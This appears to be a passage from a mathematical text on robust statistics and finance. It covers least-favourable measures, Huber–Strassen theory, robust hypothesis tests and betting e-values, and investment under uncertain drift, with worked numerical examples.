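The whole space is best until $t=6/7$, where $t-1=\tfrac{5}{12}t-\tfrac12$. The bad state alone is then best until $t=6/5$, and after that the empty event is best. The event "bad or middling" is never best, because it is better than the bad state alone only below $t=0.72$ and better than the whole space only above $t=1.2$. The middling and good states therefore drop out together at $6/7$, and the bad state drops out at $6/5$. Dividing each state's price by the ratio at which it drops out gives $Q_0=(5/12,\,0.35,\,7/30)$, the candidate from the earlier check.

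The definition of $\pi$ works only if states that have dropped out never return. Suppose $A$ minimises $w_s$ and $B$ minimises $w_t$, with $s\le t$. Then

$$w_s(A\cup B)+w_t(A\cap B)\;\le\;w_s(A)+w_t(B).$$

The prices on the two sides cancel, and the rest follows from the 2-alternating condition and from $u(A\cap B)\le u(B)$. Neither term on the left can be below its minimum, so both equal their minima, and $A\cap B$ also minimises $w_t$. When $s=t$, the intersection of two minimising events is therefore also a minimising event, so a finite space has a smallest minimising event. When $s<t$, the smallest minimising event for $t$ lies inside every minimising event for $s$. Choosing the smallest minimising event for each $t$ therefore gives events that can only shrink as $t$ grows.

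For finitely many states, the proof that $Q_0$ is least favourable takes two more steps. (Assume that every state has a positive price and a positive upper probability.)

1. *$Q_0$ gives each $A_t$ its highest probability.* At a value of $t$ where the event shrinks from $A$ to $A'$, both events minimise $w_t$, so $P^*(A)-P^*(A')=t\,[u(A)-u(A')]$. The states that drop out have $\pi=t$, and $Q_0$ therefore gives them a total probability of $u(A)-u(A')$. Adding up these differences gives $Q_0(A_t)=u(A_t)$. Since $A_t$ is the event $\pi>t$, no member of the set gives $\pi\le t$ a lower probability than $Q_0$ does.

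2. *$Q_0$ belongs to the set.* Take any event $B$. Since $A'$ minimises $w_t$, adding the states in $B\cap A$ to it cannot lower $w_t$. Together with the 2-alternating condition, this gives

$$\frac{P^*\big(B\cap(A\setminus A')\big)}{t}\;\le\;u\big(A'\cup(B\cap A)\big)-u(A')\;\le\;u(B\cap A)-u(B\cap A').$$

The left side is the probability that $Q_0$ gives to the states of $B$ that drop out at $t$. Summing over all such $t$ gives $Q_0(B)\le u(B)$. Because $\mathcal{Q}$ is the whole core, it contains $Q_0$.

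### Bronevich's algorithm for finite spaces

With finitely many states, there is no need to scan all values of $t$. Bronevich (2011), in *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case*, builds the nested events one at a time. For the investor's problem, the algorithm starts with the empty event. At each step it picks, from the events that contain the current one, the event with the highest ratio of added price to added upper probability. That ratio is the value of $\pi$ for the new states. If several events tie, the algorithm picks the most expensive.

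In the example, the ratios from the empty event are $0.5/(5/12)=1.2$ for the bad state, $0.8/(5/6)=0.96$ for "bad or middling" and 1 for the whole space, so the algorithm picks the bad state. From there, the ratios are 0.72 for adding the middling state, 0.48 for adding the good state and $0.5/(7/12)=6/7$ for adding both, so the algorithm adds both and stops after two steps.

Bronevich's version also handles two sets of distributions and describes every least-favourable pair. In an example with four outcomes, the likelihood ratio of the two sets is unique but the pair isn't. The null distribution can give one outcome any probability from 0 to 0.15, with a matching change in the alternative. If both distributions give that outcome probability zero, their likelihood ratio is undefined there, and a statistician who knows only this pair cannot decide what to do when the outcome occurs. The investor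 avoids this problem because $P^*$ is fixed and gives every state a positive price.

If all state prices are equal, the least-favourable measure is the member of the set with the highest entropy. Bronevich found that his algorithm then coincides with one that others developed for maximising entropy. The forecaster in the earlier rain example faced a small case of this entropy-maximisation problem.

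The search can be long, since $n$ states have $2^n$ events, or about a million for 20 states. Many common sets have explicit formulas that make the search unnecessary. For other sets, standard algorithms can minimise $w_t$ without listing every event, because $w_t$ is submodular. Augustin also developed a method based on linear programming that doesn't need a 2-alternating upper probability.

### The converse

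Conversely, if a compact set contains a least-favourable measure against *every* probability measure $P^*$, its upper probability must be 2-alternating. Huber and Strassen proved this for finite spaces. Bednarski (1982), in *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities*, gave a version for more general spaces, in terms of the pair of distributions that makes the data least informative. Lembcke (1988), in *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests*, proved the full converse for infinite spaces and showed that the set must also be the whole core.

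The idea is easiest to see with finitely many states. Given two events $A$ and $B$, choose prices that put almost all the weight on $A\cap B$, most of the remainder on the rest of $A\cup B$, and very little elsewhere. A least-favourable measure against such prices gives both $A\cap B$ and $A\cup B$ nearly their highest probabilities. Making the prices more and more extreme produces, in the limit, a member $Q$ of the set that attains both. Then

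$$u(A\cup B)+u(A\cap B)=Q(A\cup B)+Q(A\cap B)=Q(A)+Q(B)\le u(A)+u(B).$$

The argument uses very lopsided prices, which an actual market may never have. Föllmer and colleagues stress that the converse requires a least-favourable measure against every $P^*$, whereas an investor faces only one $P^*$.

To illustrate the difference with the two coins, let the state prices be 0.3 for each outcome where the first coin lands heads and 0.2 for each where it lands tails. The measure that gives all four outcomes probability 1/4 is then least favourable. Its price ratio $\pi$ depends only on the first coin, whose odds are known, so every measure in the set gives $\pi\le t$ the same probability.

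Now let the price of two heads be 0.4 and the price of each other outcome be 0.2. For logarithmic utility, the measure with the lowest relative entropy makes the coins agree with probability 0.586. For square-root utility, the measure with the lowest chi-square divergence makes them agree with probability 0.571. A universal measure would have to minimise both divergences, so none exists at these prices.

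A least-favourable measure can also exist in a market with uncertain drift, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem's conditions are therefore a convenient way to establish existence, but an investor whose set of priors fails them should still check whether such a measure exists at the actual prices.

Huber and Strassen wrote in 1973 that all the neighbourhoods then customarily used to describe approximate knowledge had a 2-alternating upper probability. Some sets now in common use do not. *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014) states that least-favourable pairs in Huber and Strassen's sense do not exist for neighbourhoods defined by the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that minimax robust tests may not exist for sets defined by relative entropy.

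With three states, upper probabilities can only put a floor and a ceiling on each state's probability, so a core has straight edges. A set bounded by relative entropy has a curved edge, so it isn't a core. By Lembcke's result, there is therefore some list of prices for which it has no least-favourable measure.

### General interval probability

Augustin argues that statisticians overinterpreted the converse. For a long time they worked almost exclusively with 2-alternating upper probabilities, because they believed that the theory could not be extended beyond them. He extends it to Kurt Weichselberger's general concept of interval probability, in which each event has a lower and an upper probability and the only requirement is that the set of compatible measures attains these bounds, at least in the limit.

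The earlier test between two ranges of a normal mean belongs to this wider class. Augustin proves that such a pair exists for every one-parameter family in which the likelihood ratio always rises with the observation. The pair consists of the distributions at the two endpoints, one from each range, that are closest to each other. According to Augustin, allowing a range of parameters in familiar families such as the normal distribution generally gives upper probabilities that aren't 2-alternating.

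He also shows how to combine two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the mean is between 0 and 1 under the null and between 2 and 3 under the alternative, and 5% of the measurements may be gross errors. The statistician can deal with the means first, which leaves the normal distributions with means 1 and 2, and then allow for gross errors in only those two distributions. Under some regularity conditions, a least-favourable pair for this simpler problem is also least favourable for the original one. Since the simpler problem has 2-alternating upper probabilities, Huber's clipped likelihood ratio solves it.

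If no pair works for all cut-offs, a statistician with a fixed limit on false alarms may need only a *locally* least-favourable pair, which works for that limit. Augustin proves that local pairs exist whenever the lower probabilities of growing events converge to the lower probability of their union. In finance, the counterpart is a problem-specific prior. An investor with a budget of 0.05 and utility $\min(x,1)$ solves the same problem as a statistician testing the null $P^*$ against $\mathcal{Q}$ with a 5% limit on false alarms. No one has proved a product theorem for local pairs, so a statistician who collects more data may have to solve a new problem.

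### Comonotonic independence and Choquet expected utility

The 2-alternating condition also has a meaning for preferences. Two payoffs are *comonotonic* if no change of state raises one and lowers the other. In a 1989 paper of his own, David Schmeidler proposed that a person's preference between two payoffs should not change when both are mixed with a third, provided all three are pairwise comonotonic. This axiom, comonotonic independence, is stronger than the certainty independence of Gilboa and Schmeidler, because a constant is comonotonic with every payoff. It still allows hedging between payoffs that move in opposite directions.

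Föllmer and colleagues explain that a robust decision maker satisfies this axiom exactly when the upper probability is 2-alternating. (The set of priors is here the largest one that represents the preferences.) The robust value of an option with non-negative utilities is then a Choquet integral,

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_Q[U(X)]=\int_0^\infty \ell\big(U(X)>s\big)\,ds,\qquad \ell(A)=1-u(A^c),$$

where $\ell(A)$ is the lowest probability that any member of the set gives to $A$. Economists call this rule Choquet expected utility.

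To evaluate an option, one starts from its lowest utility and multiplies each further gain by the lower probability of getting at least that much. In the example with a cap of 5/12, let the utilities be 0, 1 and 3 in the bad, middling and good states. The lower probability of "middling or good" is 7/12, and that of "good" is 1/6. The value is

$$1\cdot\tfrac{7}{12}+2\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac{11}{12}.$$

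This is also the expected utility under $G=(5/12,5/12,1/6)$, the worst-case distribution for every payoff that rises from the bad state to the good one. Because these payoffs share a worst case, when they are measured in utility the value of their sum equals the sum of their values, and combining them provides no hedge.

The two-coin example violates comonotonic independence. Suppose one bet yields a utility of 1 if both coins show heads, and another yields 1 if at least one does. The bets are comonotonic, and their robust values are 0 and 1/2. Together they yield one unit for each head, which has an expected utility of 1 however the coins are linked. Holding both bets therefore removes the uncertainty about expected utility that comes from the unknown link, even though the bets never move in opposite directions. Someone who knows the odds of each coin but not how they are linked has a good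 reason to value the combination at 1 instead of 1/2, the sum of the separate values, so comonotonic independence is hard to treat as a requirement of rationality. Augustin quotes a similar judgement by the statistician Peter Walley, who saw no argument for the corresponding condition on lower probabilities beyond its computational convenience.

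## Explicit least-favourable measures for common uncertainty sets

For many common sets of priors, the least-favourable measure follows from comparing prices with the investor's best estimate $P$. The price density $Z=dP^*/dP$ is the price of a state divided by its estimated probability.

One market illustrates most of the sets. Let $x$ be the standardised return of a share index over about six years. Under the pricing measure $P^*$ it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and under the estimate $P$ its mean is 1. The price density is then $Z=e^{1/2-x}$, so payoffs in bad outcomes are expensive. An investor with a budget of 1 and logarithmic utility who trusts $P$ buys the payoff $1/Z=e^{x-1/2}$, which has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for holding cash.

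### Contamination and the truncated likelihood ratio

The ε-contamination set around $P$ contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H$, where $H$ can be any distribution. It suits someone who trusts $P$ as a model for most of the data but expects a few typing errors or broken instruments. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, showed that when each of two hypotheses is replaced by such a set, a test based on a censored likelihood ratio is minimax.

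Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the two central distributions and $L=p_1/p_0$ their likelihood ratio. To cause as many false alarms as possible, an opponent adds the contamination to $p_0$ where $L$ is high. The added probability lowers the ratio there, so the opponent spreads it to keep the ratio level at some $c''$:

$$q_0=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 & \text{where } L<c'',\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1/c'' & \text{where } L\ge c''.\end{cases}$$

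The density must integrate to 1, which gives the truncation equation

$$\frac{P_1[L\ge c'']}{c''}-P_0[L\ge c'']=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The same argument for $p_1$ gives a lower cut-off $c'$. The ratio $q_1/q_0$ is $L$ with values below $c'$ raised to $c'$ and values above $c''$ lowered to $c''$.

For a test of N(0,1) against N(1,1), the ratio is $L=e^{x-1/2}$. Write $b=\tfrac12+\ln c''$ for the observation at which the upper cut-off applies, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ the equation becomes

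$$e^{1/2-b}\,[1-\Phi(b-1)]-[1-\Phi(b)]=0.0526,$$

with the solution $b=1.45$ and $c''=2.587$. By symmetry, $c'=1/c''=0.387$. An observation of 10 would multiply the odds by more than 13,000 in the ordinary test, but by only 2.59 in the robust one. The protection affects ordinary data too, because about 40% of the observations from either normal distribution lie beyond the cut-offs.

A total-variation set is larger than a contamination set with the same ε. It contains every distribution that differs from the central one by at most ε on every event, so probability can disappear from some places as well as appear in others. The test again truncates the likelihood ratio, but for $\varepsilon=0.05$ the cut-offs tighten to 0.44 and 2.26. The two total-variation sets overlap once ε reaches 0.19, compared with 0.28 for contamination, and no test can then separate them.

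A test tuned to a slightly too small ε can fail completely. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* constructs pairs of distributions for which such a test has error probabilities that sum to nearly 1 in large samples. Choosing ε slightly too large may sharply increase the number of observations required.

### Lower and upper bounds on probabilities

The investor knows the prices, so only the beliefs need a set around them. Suppose the set contains every $Q$ whose density relative to $P$ lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. The least-favourable measure is

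$$\frac{dQ_0}{dP}=\min\{u,\ \max\{l,\ Z/k\}\}.$$

Each least-favourable probability is the corresponding price divided by a constant $k$, set to $l$ if the result is below $l$ and to $u$ if it is above $u$. The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1.

$Q_0$ satisfies the definition because the price ratio $\pi$ is below $k$ only where $Q_0$ is at its lower bound, so for $t<k$ every member of the set gives the event $\pi\le t$ at least as much probability as $Q_0$ does. The ratio is above $k$ only where $Q_0$ is at its upper bound, so for $t\ge k$ no member gives the event $\pi>t$ more probability than $Q_0$ does. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* solves the corresponding problem for two hypotheses, each with a lower and an upper bound on its density. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* notes that, with lower bounds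 alone, the solution includes Huber's as a special case.

Contamination imposes only a lower bound, $l=1-\varepsilon$. The price ratio is then $\pi=\min(Z,c)/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $c$ solves the truncation equation with $P$ in place of $P_0$ and $P^*$ in place of $P_1$. It has no lower cut-off, because the prices are certain. In the index market with $\varepsilon=0.05$, $c$ is again 2.587, and an investor with logarithmic utility buys $0.95\,e^{x-1/2}$ or 0.367, whichever is larger. The payoff is flat across the expensive states, so it includes insurance against disasters that the model may have missed. Under this set, the robust value of a payoff is

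$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_P[U(X)]+\varepsilon\,\inf U(X),$$

which is Ellsberg's weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case.

Imposing only the upper bound $dQ/dP\le1/\lambda$, with λ between 0 and 1, gives the set behind Average Value at Risk, a risk measure also called expected shortfall. A payoff's lowest expectation over this set is its average over the worst fraction λ of outcomes. *On the Sample Complexity* interprets each member of the set as the distribution that remains after someone selectively deletes at most a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the data. For example, an investor may worry that the best outcomes in a historical record will not recur.

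The least-favourable measure now has $\pi=\lambda\max(Z,c)$. If $Z$ has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function under $P$, a formula that Schied gives in terms of quantiles amounts to

$$P[Z\le c]-\frac{P^*[Z\le c]}{c}=1-\lambda.$$

(If $Z$ never exceeds $1/\lambda$, the set contains $P^*$ and the investor holds cash.) Wealth is flat across the cheap states, where the investor would otherwise make the largest bets. With $\lambda=0.95$, the payoff in the index market is $1.053\,e^{x-1/2}$ up to a maximum of 5.05, which it reaches in the best 14% of outcomes under $P$. Risk managers usually use a much smaller $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.025$, the maximum payoff is below 1.001, so the investor would hold almost nothing but cash.

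A total-variation set produces both effects. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* derives the cut-offs for a finite number of states. In the present notation, $\pi$ is $Z$ restricted to the interval from $a$ to $b$, where

$$P[Z\le a]-\frac{P^*[Z\le a]}{a}=\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{P^*[Z\ge b]}{b}-P[Z\ge b]=\varepsilon.$$

The same equations work for the index. The least-favourable measure takes probability ε from the cheapest states and adds it to the most expensive ones. The table compares the three sets at 5%, with all values in logarithmic utility.

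| Set | Robust payoff | Worst case | Worst case of the plan based on $P$ | Robust plan if $P$ is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.05 | $0.95\,e^{x-1/2}$, at least 0.367 | 0.407 | −∞ | 0.481 |
| Density bound, λ = 0.95 | $1.053\,e^{x-1/2}$, at most 5.05 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.478 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.05 | $e^{x-1/2}$, between 0.378 and 4.80 | 0.331 | −∞ | 0.458 |

The plan based on $P$ pays almost nothing in the worst outcomes. Contamination can put 5% of the probability on those outcomes, so the plan has no finite guarantee against it. Under the density bound, the probability of a bad outcome rises by at most 5.3%, so the same plan loses much less. The robust plans lose little if $P$ is right, at most 0.042 out of 0.5.

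### Events that the market model rules out

On infinite spaces, contamination and total-variation sets need a restriction before Schied's theorem applies to them, because some members give positive probability to events that the market model rules out. In the index market, for example, one member of the contamination set puts 5% of the probability on the single point $x=2$, which has probability zero under both $P$ and $P^*$. (The other half of Schied's requirement holds: since $P$ itself belongs to the set, every event with a positive price has a positive probability under some member.)

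With such members, the robust problem has no clear meaning. As Föllmer and colleagues point out, the market model determines the outcome of a continuous trading strategy only up to events of probability zero. Changing the payoff at one point would not change the strategy but could change the robust value. This difficulty does not arise when there are finitely many states and each has a positive price.

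The remedy is to keep only the members that assign probability zero to every event that has probability zero under $P$. Contamination can then concentrate near a point but not exactly on it, and the lowest utility in the formula for the robust value excludes events of probability zero. The least-favourable measures in the table already satisfy this restriction, so the payoffs and guarantees don't change.

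Schied gives a broader set of this kind, based on a result of Huber. It limits only how far the distribution function of one observable can fall below its estimate:

$$Q[Y<t]\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,P[Y<t]-\delta\qquad\text{for all } t.$$

If the price density of $Y$ increases with $Y$, the price ratio is again a truncated version of that density. In the index market, setting $Y=-x$, $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.05$ gives the same least-favourable measure as total variation, so the guarantee of 0.331 also holds for every distribution function within 0.05 of the estimated one.

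The restriction doesn't make the sets compact, because contamination can concentrate in smaller and smaller intervals. Checking the definition directly still works. For tests between two total-variation sets, Bednarski replaced each set with a smaller, compact one whose members have bounded densities, and showed that the optimal test stays the same. His method doesn't extend to pure contamination.

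### Concave distortions of one probability

All three sets belong to a larger family in which the upper probability of an event depends only on its estimated probability, $u(A)=\psi(P(A))$, where ψ is increasing and concave. For events with positive probability, $\psi(p)$ is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$ for contamination, $\min(p+\varepsilon,1)$ for total variation and $\min(p/\lambda,1)$ for the density bound. An investor with such a set treats equally probable events alike but allows their probabilities to be higher than estimated. Such distortions come from Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory of choice, in which a person's attitude to risk changes the weights on probabilities instead of the utility of money.

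Such upper probabilities are 2-alternating. If ψ is also continuous with $\psi(0)=0$, Föllmer and colleagues show that the set is compact for a suitable topology on any standard space, so a least-favourable measure exists. In 2004 Schied knew of a formula for it only in the case of the density bound, and proposed solving a nonlinear optimisation problem in two real parameters. Schied narrows the search in *On the Neyman-Pearson problem for law-invariant risk measures and robust utility functionals* by proving that some optimal solution is a monotone function of the price density.

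The Huber–Strassen construction has a simple geometric form here, at least when $Z$ has a continuous distribution. For each $p$, let $h(p)$ be the total price of the most expensive states with total probability $p$ under $P$. The construction plots $h(p)$ against $\psi(p)$ and uses the lowest concave curve on or above the plot. The curve's slope at a state's position is that state's price ratio $\pi$. Where the curve coincides with a smooth plot, the slope is $Z/\psi'(p)$. Where it bridges a gap with a straight line, the ratio and the payoff are constant. A jump of $\psi$ at zero, as in contamination, makes the payoff constant across the most expensive states. If $\psi$ reaches 1 before $p$ does, as with the density bound, the payoff is constant across the cheapest states.

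For example, let $\psi(p)=2p-p^2$. The robust value of a payoff is then the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from $P$. In the index market, the candidate ratio

$$\frac{Z}{\psi'(p)}=\frac{e^{1/2-x}}{2\,[1-\Phi(x-1)]}$$

falls until $x$ is about 1.30 and then rises again, so the curve needs a straight segment. Solving numerically for its starting point gives $x=0.84$. The investor with logarithmic utility buys $2[1-\Phi(x-1)]\,e^{x-1/2}$ below that point and a constant 1.58 above it, which covers 56% of the outcomes under $P$. Even for this simple distortion, the starting point has no closed form.

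Bednarski found that the exact shape of ψ matters less in testing, where the optimal statistic is usually an increasing function of a truncated likelihood ratio. He doubted that the extra transformation has much influence in small samples, and concluded that technical convenience is a good reason for choosing one set over another. The choice matters more to an investor, because the transformation determines how much money each state pays.

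### Weak information

An investor may have a firm forecast for one quantity and no opinion about anything else. Fabrice Baudoin studied this case in 2002 under the name *weak information*. The investor knows the distribution ν of an observable $Y$, such as the final level of an index, and takes seriously every measure that agrees with ν and assigns probability zero to the events that $P^*$ rules out. Let μ be the distribution of $Y$ under $P^*$. The least-favourable measure is

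$$dQ_0=\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}(Y)\,dP^*.$$

The least-favourable measure gives $Y$ the forecast distribution and has the same conditional probabilities given $Y$ as the pricing measure. The price ratio, $\pi=(d\mu/d\nu)(Y)$, therefore depends only on $Y$. Since every member of the set gives $Y$ the same distribution, they all give the event $\pi\le t$ the same probability, and the definition holds with equality for every member and every $t$.

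Suppose the market also contains shares in a single company, and the investor has a forecast only for the index return $x$, normal with mean 1. The investor with logarithmic utility still buys the payoff $e^{x-1/2}$ and does not bet on how the company will do relative to the index. The expected utility is 0.5 under every measure in the set, so having no opinion about the company doesn't risk a worse result, but the investor gives up any gain from a correct opinion.

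Schied also shows that this set meets the conditions of the Huber–Strassen theorem, though he proves it in an unusual order. He first constructs a least-favourable measure against every possible pricing measure, then uses the converse of the theorem to show that the upper probability is 2-alternating. The observable can consist of several quantities, provided the investor knows their joint distribution. Knowing only their separate distributions isn't enough, as the earlier example with two linked coins showed.

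### Robust tests as bets

The truncated ratio also supplies e-values for robust tests by betting. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets all of it on each observation. Each bet multiplies the wealth by an e-value, whose expectation must be at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth makes it grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, construct such a bet when the data may come from any distribution within total-variation distance ε of $P_0$. Let $R$ be Huber's truncated ratio for contamination. Since $R$ lies between $c'$ and $c''$, moving from $P_0$ to another distribution in the set can raise its expectation by at most $(c''-c')\varepsilon$. The factor

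$$\frac{R(x)}{E_{P_0}[R]+(c''-c')\,\varepsilon}$$

therefore has an expectation of at most 1 throughout the set. For N(0,1) against N(1,1) with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the denominator is 1.027, so one observation can multiply the wealth by at most 2.52 and cannot reduce it below 38% of its previous level.

By Ville's inequality, under the null, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most α. A statistician can therefore look at the data after every observation and reject the null at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Saha and Ramdas prove that the test remains valid when an adversary chooses each contamination after seeing all earlier observations. Huber didn't specify how to set the thresholds of his sequential test for a required false-alarm rate.

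They also give a lower bound on the growth rate of wealth if the alternative is true. In the normal example, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.293 per observation if the data are clean, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary likelihood ratio. Under the worst distribution within 0.05 of N(1,1), it grows by 0.198. The likelihood ratio of the least-favourable pair for total variation guarantees 0.202, the highest rate that any bet can guarantee. That ratio needs no correction in the denominator because its expectation is highest under the null member of the pair, where it equals 1.

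The 2024 paper proved that its rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most $2\varepsilon\ln(c''/c')+\ln(1+2(c''-c')\varepsilon)$, but left open whether it falls short at all. In this example the bound is 0.389, almost twice the optimal rate, while the actual shortfall is 0.004. As ε approaches zero, the growth rate approaches that of the ordinary likelihood ratio.

Saha and Ramdas extend the method to hypotheses that contain many distributions even before contamination. When the alternative is unknown, the gambler estimates it from past observations with a robust statistic such as the median, and bets as if the estimate were correct. The false-alarm guarantee holds without assumptions about the estimate, but the growth results assume that it converges. In simulations where 1% of the data came from a very heavy-tailed distribution, wealth from the robust bets didn't grow under the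 null, while wealth from the ordinary ratio fluctuated wildly. These results are averages of only ten runs.

A bet designed for the least-favourable pair can increase wealth slowly when the true distribution is easier to detect than the least-favourable alternative. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* gives an example with four categories, where the null is the total-variation set of radius 0.05 around equal probabilities. The bet for the least-favourable pair multiplies the wealth by 1.067 for one category, 0.9 for another and 1 for the remaining two. Under the distribution that generated the simulated data, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.015 per observation on average. A gambler who knew that distribution could achieve 0.059.

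The paper's alternative is to estimate the distribution from past data and recompute the truncation after every observation. Across 10,000 simulations, this adaptive bet needed 98 observations on average to reject the null at the 5% level, compared with 195 for the least-favourable bet and 53 for the gambler who knew the distribution. With $d$ categories, after $n$ observations the adaptive bet's log wealth is at most $\ln\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}$ below that of the best fixed bet chosen in hindsight. For four categories and 500 observations this bound is 16.9, while the log wealth of the gambler who knew the distribution would be about 29.5 on average.

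## Uncertain drift and volatility in continuous-time markets

The uncertainty sets in the previous section allow for errors in the probabilities of outcomes. An investor who trades over many years is more likely to doubt a parameter of a model, such as a share's average return. The usual model is the Black–Scholes market, which has a riskless asset that grows at the rate $r$ and a stock whose price $S$ follows

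$$\frac{dS_t}{S_t}=\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t.$$

Here $W$ is a Brownian motion, so its changes over a short time $dt$ are normal with mean 0 and variance $dt$, and don't depend on the past. The drift $\mu$ is the stock's average return per year, and the volatility $\sigma$ is the size of its fluctuations. The market is complete, because an investor who trades continuously can produce any payoff that depends on the path of the stock price. Under the pricing measure $P^*$, the drift equals $r$.

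Drift is much harder to estimate than volatility. If the volatility is 20%, 25 years of prices give an estimate of the drift with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Recording the price more often doesn't help, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the first and last prices. One year of daily returns gives an estimate of the volatility with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

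A cautious investor might therefore treat the volatility as known and consider every measure under which the drift stays between, say, 3% and 9%. The drift may change over time and react to past prices. The Huber–Strassen theorem doesn't cover this set, because it requires that for any two nested events, some measure in the set gives both their highest probability. The stock is most likely to end the year above its starting price if the drift is always 9%. A smaller event is that the stock does this after standing more than 20% below its starting price at mid-year. A drift below 9% in the first half of the year makes this smaller event more likely than a constant 9% drift would, so no measure in the set gives both events their highest probability.

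### Schied's drift theorem

Schied proved that such a set nevertheless contains a least-favourable measure against $P^*$. With one stock, it is the measure under which the drift is always as close as possible to the riskless rate. With several stocks, $\sigma_t$ is a matrix, and the least-favourable drift is the one in the allowed set $C_t$ that minimises the length of the vector

$$\theta_t=\sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-r).$$

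For a single stock, $\theta$ is the Sharpe ratio, the average return in excess of the riskless rate per unit of volatility. The theorem assumes that $C_t$ is bounded, closed and convex, and that neither $C_t$ nor $\sigma_t$ depends on random events. Both may change over time, as long as the volatility and the nearest drift change continuously.

The scaling by volatility matters when there are several stocks. Suppose two independent stocks have volatilities of 20% and 40%. The investor knows that their excess returns sum to 10% and that neither is negative, but not how the 10% divides between them. The point closest to zero would be 5% for each stock without scaling, but is 2% for the first and 8% for the second with scaling. An ordinary investor with constant relative risk aversion who believes the excess returns are 2% and 8% holds equal amounts of the two stocks. This makes sense as a robust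 choice because the average return on equal amounts depends only on the sum, which the investor knows.

### Why the nearest drift is the worst

With one stock and constant parameters, the result follows from the sufficient condition of Bernard and colleagues. If every allowed drift exceeds the riskless rate, the lowest drift makes the final stock price stochastically smallest, and the likelihood ratio for that drift rises with the final price.

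With several stocks, another prior in the set may give one stock a higher drift than $Q_0$ does and another stock a lower one, so this comparison is no longer enough. Schied instead shows that $Q_0$ minimises every convex divergence, $E_{P^*}[\Phi(dQ/dP^*)]$. The proof converts uncertainty about drift into uncertainty about volatility in three steps.

1. *The likelihood ratio behaves like an asset price.* Let $Z^Q_t$ be the likelihood ratio of $Q$ to $P^*$ given the prices up to time $t$. It starts at 1 and follows $dZ^Q_t=Z^Q_t\,\theta^Q_t\,dW^*_t$, where $W^*$ is a Brownian motion under $P^*$. This is the equation for an asset with no drift and a volatility of $|\theta^Q_t|$. The measure $Q_0$ gives this asset the lowest possible volatility, $|\theta^0_t|$, at every moment.

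2. *A divergence is the price of a claim on this asset.* The expectation $E_{P^*}[\Phi(Z^Q_T)]$ is the price of a payoff $\Phi(Z^Q_T)$ at the final date $T$. Since $\Phi$ is convex, the payoff resembles that of an option.

3. *Convex claims cost least at the lowest volatility.* Let $v(t,z)$ be the price of the claim at time $t$ if the asset stands at $z$ and has volatility $|\theta^0|$ from then on. This function is convex in $z$ and satisfies the Black–Scholes equation $v_t+\tfrac12|\theta^0_t|^2z^2v_{zz}=0$. If the asset's actual volatility is $|\theta^Q_t|$, Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, gives

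$$dv(t,Z^Q_t)=v_z\,dZ^Q_t+\tfrac12\,(Z^Q_t)^2\,v_{zz}\,\big(|\theta^Q_t|^2-|\theta^0_t|^2\big)\,dt.$$

The first term has zero expectation under $P^*$, and the second is never negative. The expected value of $v$ therefore cannot fall over time, so $E_{P^*}[\Phi(Z^Q_T)]$ is at least $v(0,1)$, which is the divergence of $Q_0$.

The last step, which comes from work on option prices by Nicole El Karoui and colleagues (1998), depends on $\theta^0$ being deterministic. The asset's future growth factor is then independent of its current level, so $v(t,z)$ is an average of functions $\Phi(zY)$, each convex in $z$. If $\theta^0$ depends on past prices, $v$ may not be convex in $z$.

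The link with options is clearest for total variation, which equals the price of a call option on $Z^Q$ with a strike of 1. If the riskless rate is 1% and the volatility is 20%, constant drifts of 3% and 9% have Sharpe ratios of 0.1 and 0.4. Over ten years, the option costs 0.126 at the lower ratio and 0.473 at the higher one. A statistician with ten years of prices would therefore find a drift of 3% much harder to distinguish from the riskless rate than a drift of 9%.

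### What the robust investor holds

An ordinary investor with constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$ who knows the drift keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock,

$$w=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

This is Robert Merton's formula from 1969. Holding a constant share $w$ is as good as growing wealth risklessly at the rate $r+w(\mu-r)-\tfrac12\gamma\sigma^2w^2$. The table uses both formulas, with $r=1\%$, $\sigma=20\%$ and $\gamma=2$, to compare the robust investor with one who trusts the midpoint of the range.

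| Range of drifts | Drift the robust investor acts on | Robust holding | Guaranteed growth rate | Holding based on the midpoint | Its guaranteed growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 9% | 3% | 25% | 1.25% | 62.5% | 0.69% |
| 0% to 6% | 1% | 0 | 1.00% | 25% | 0.50% |
| −3% to 0% | 0% | −12.5% | 1.06% | −31.25% | 0.92% |

In the last row the investor sells the stock short, so the worst case is the *highest* drift in the range. In all three rows, an investor who trusts the midpoint has a worse guarantee than holding cash would give. The robust investor has a better guarantee but does worse if the midpoint is right. With a true drift of 6%, the first row's robust holding is worth a growth rate of 2.00%, against 2.56% for the midpoint investor's larger holding.

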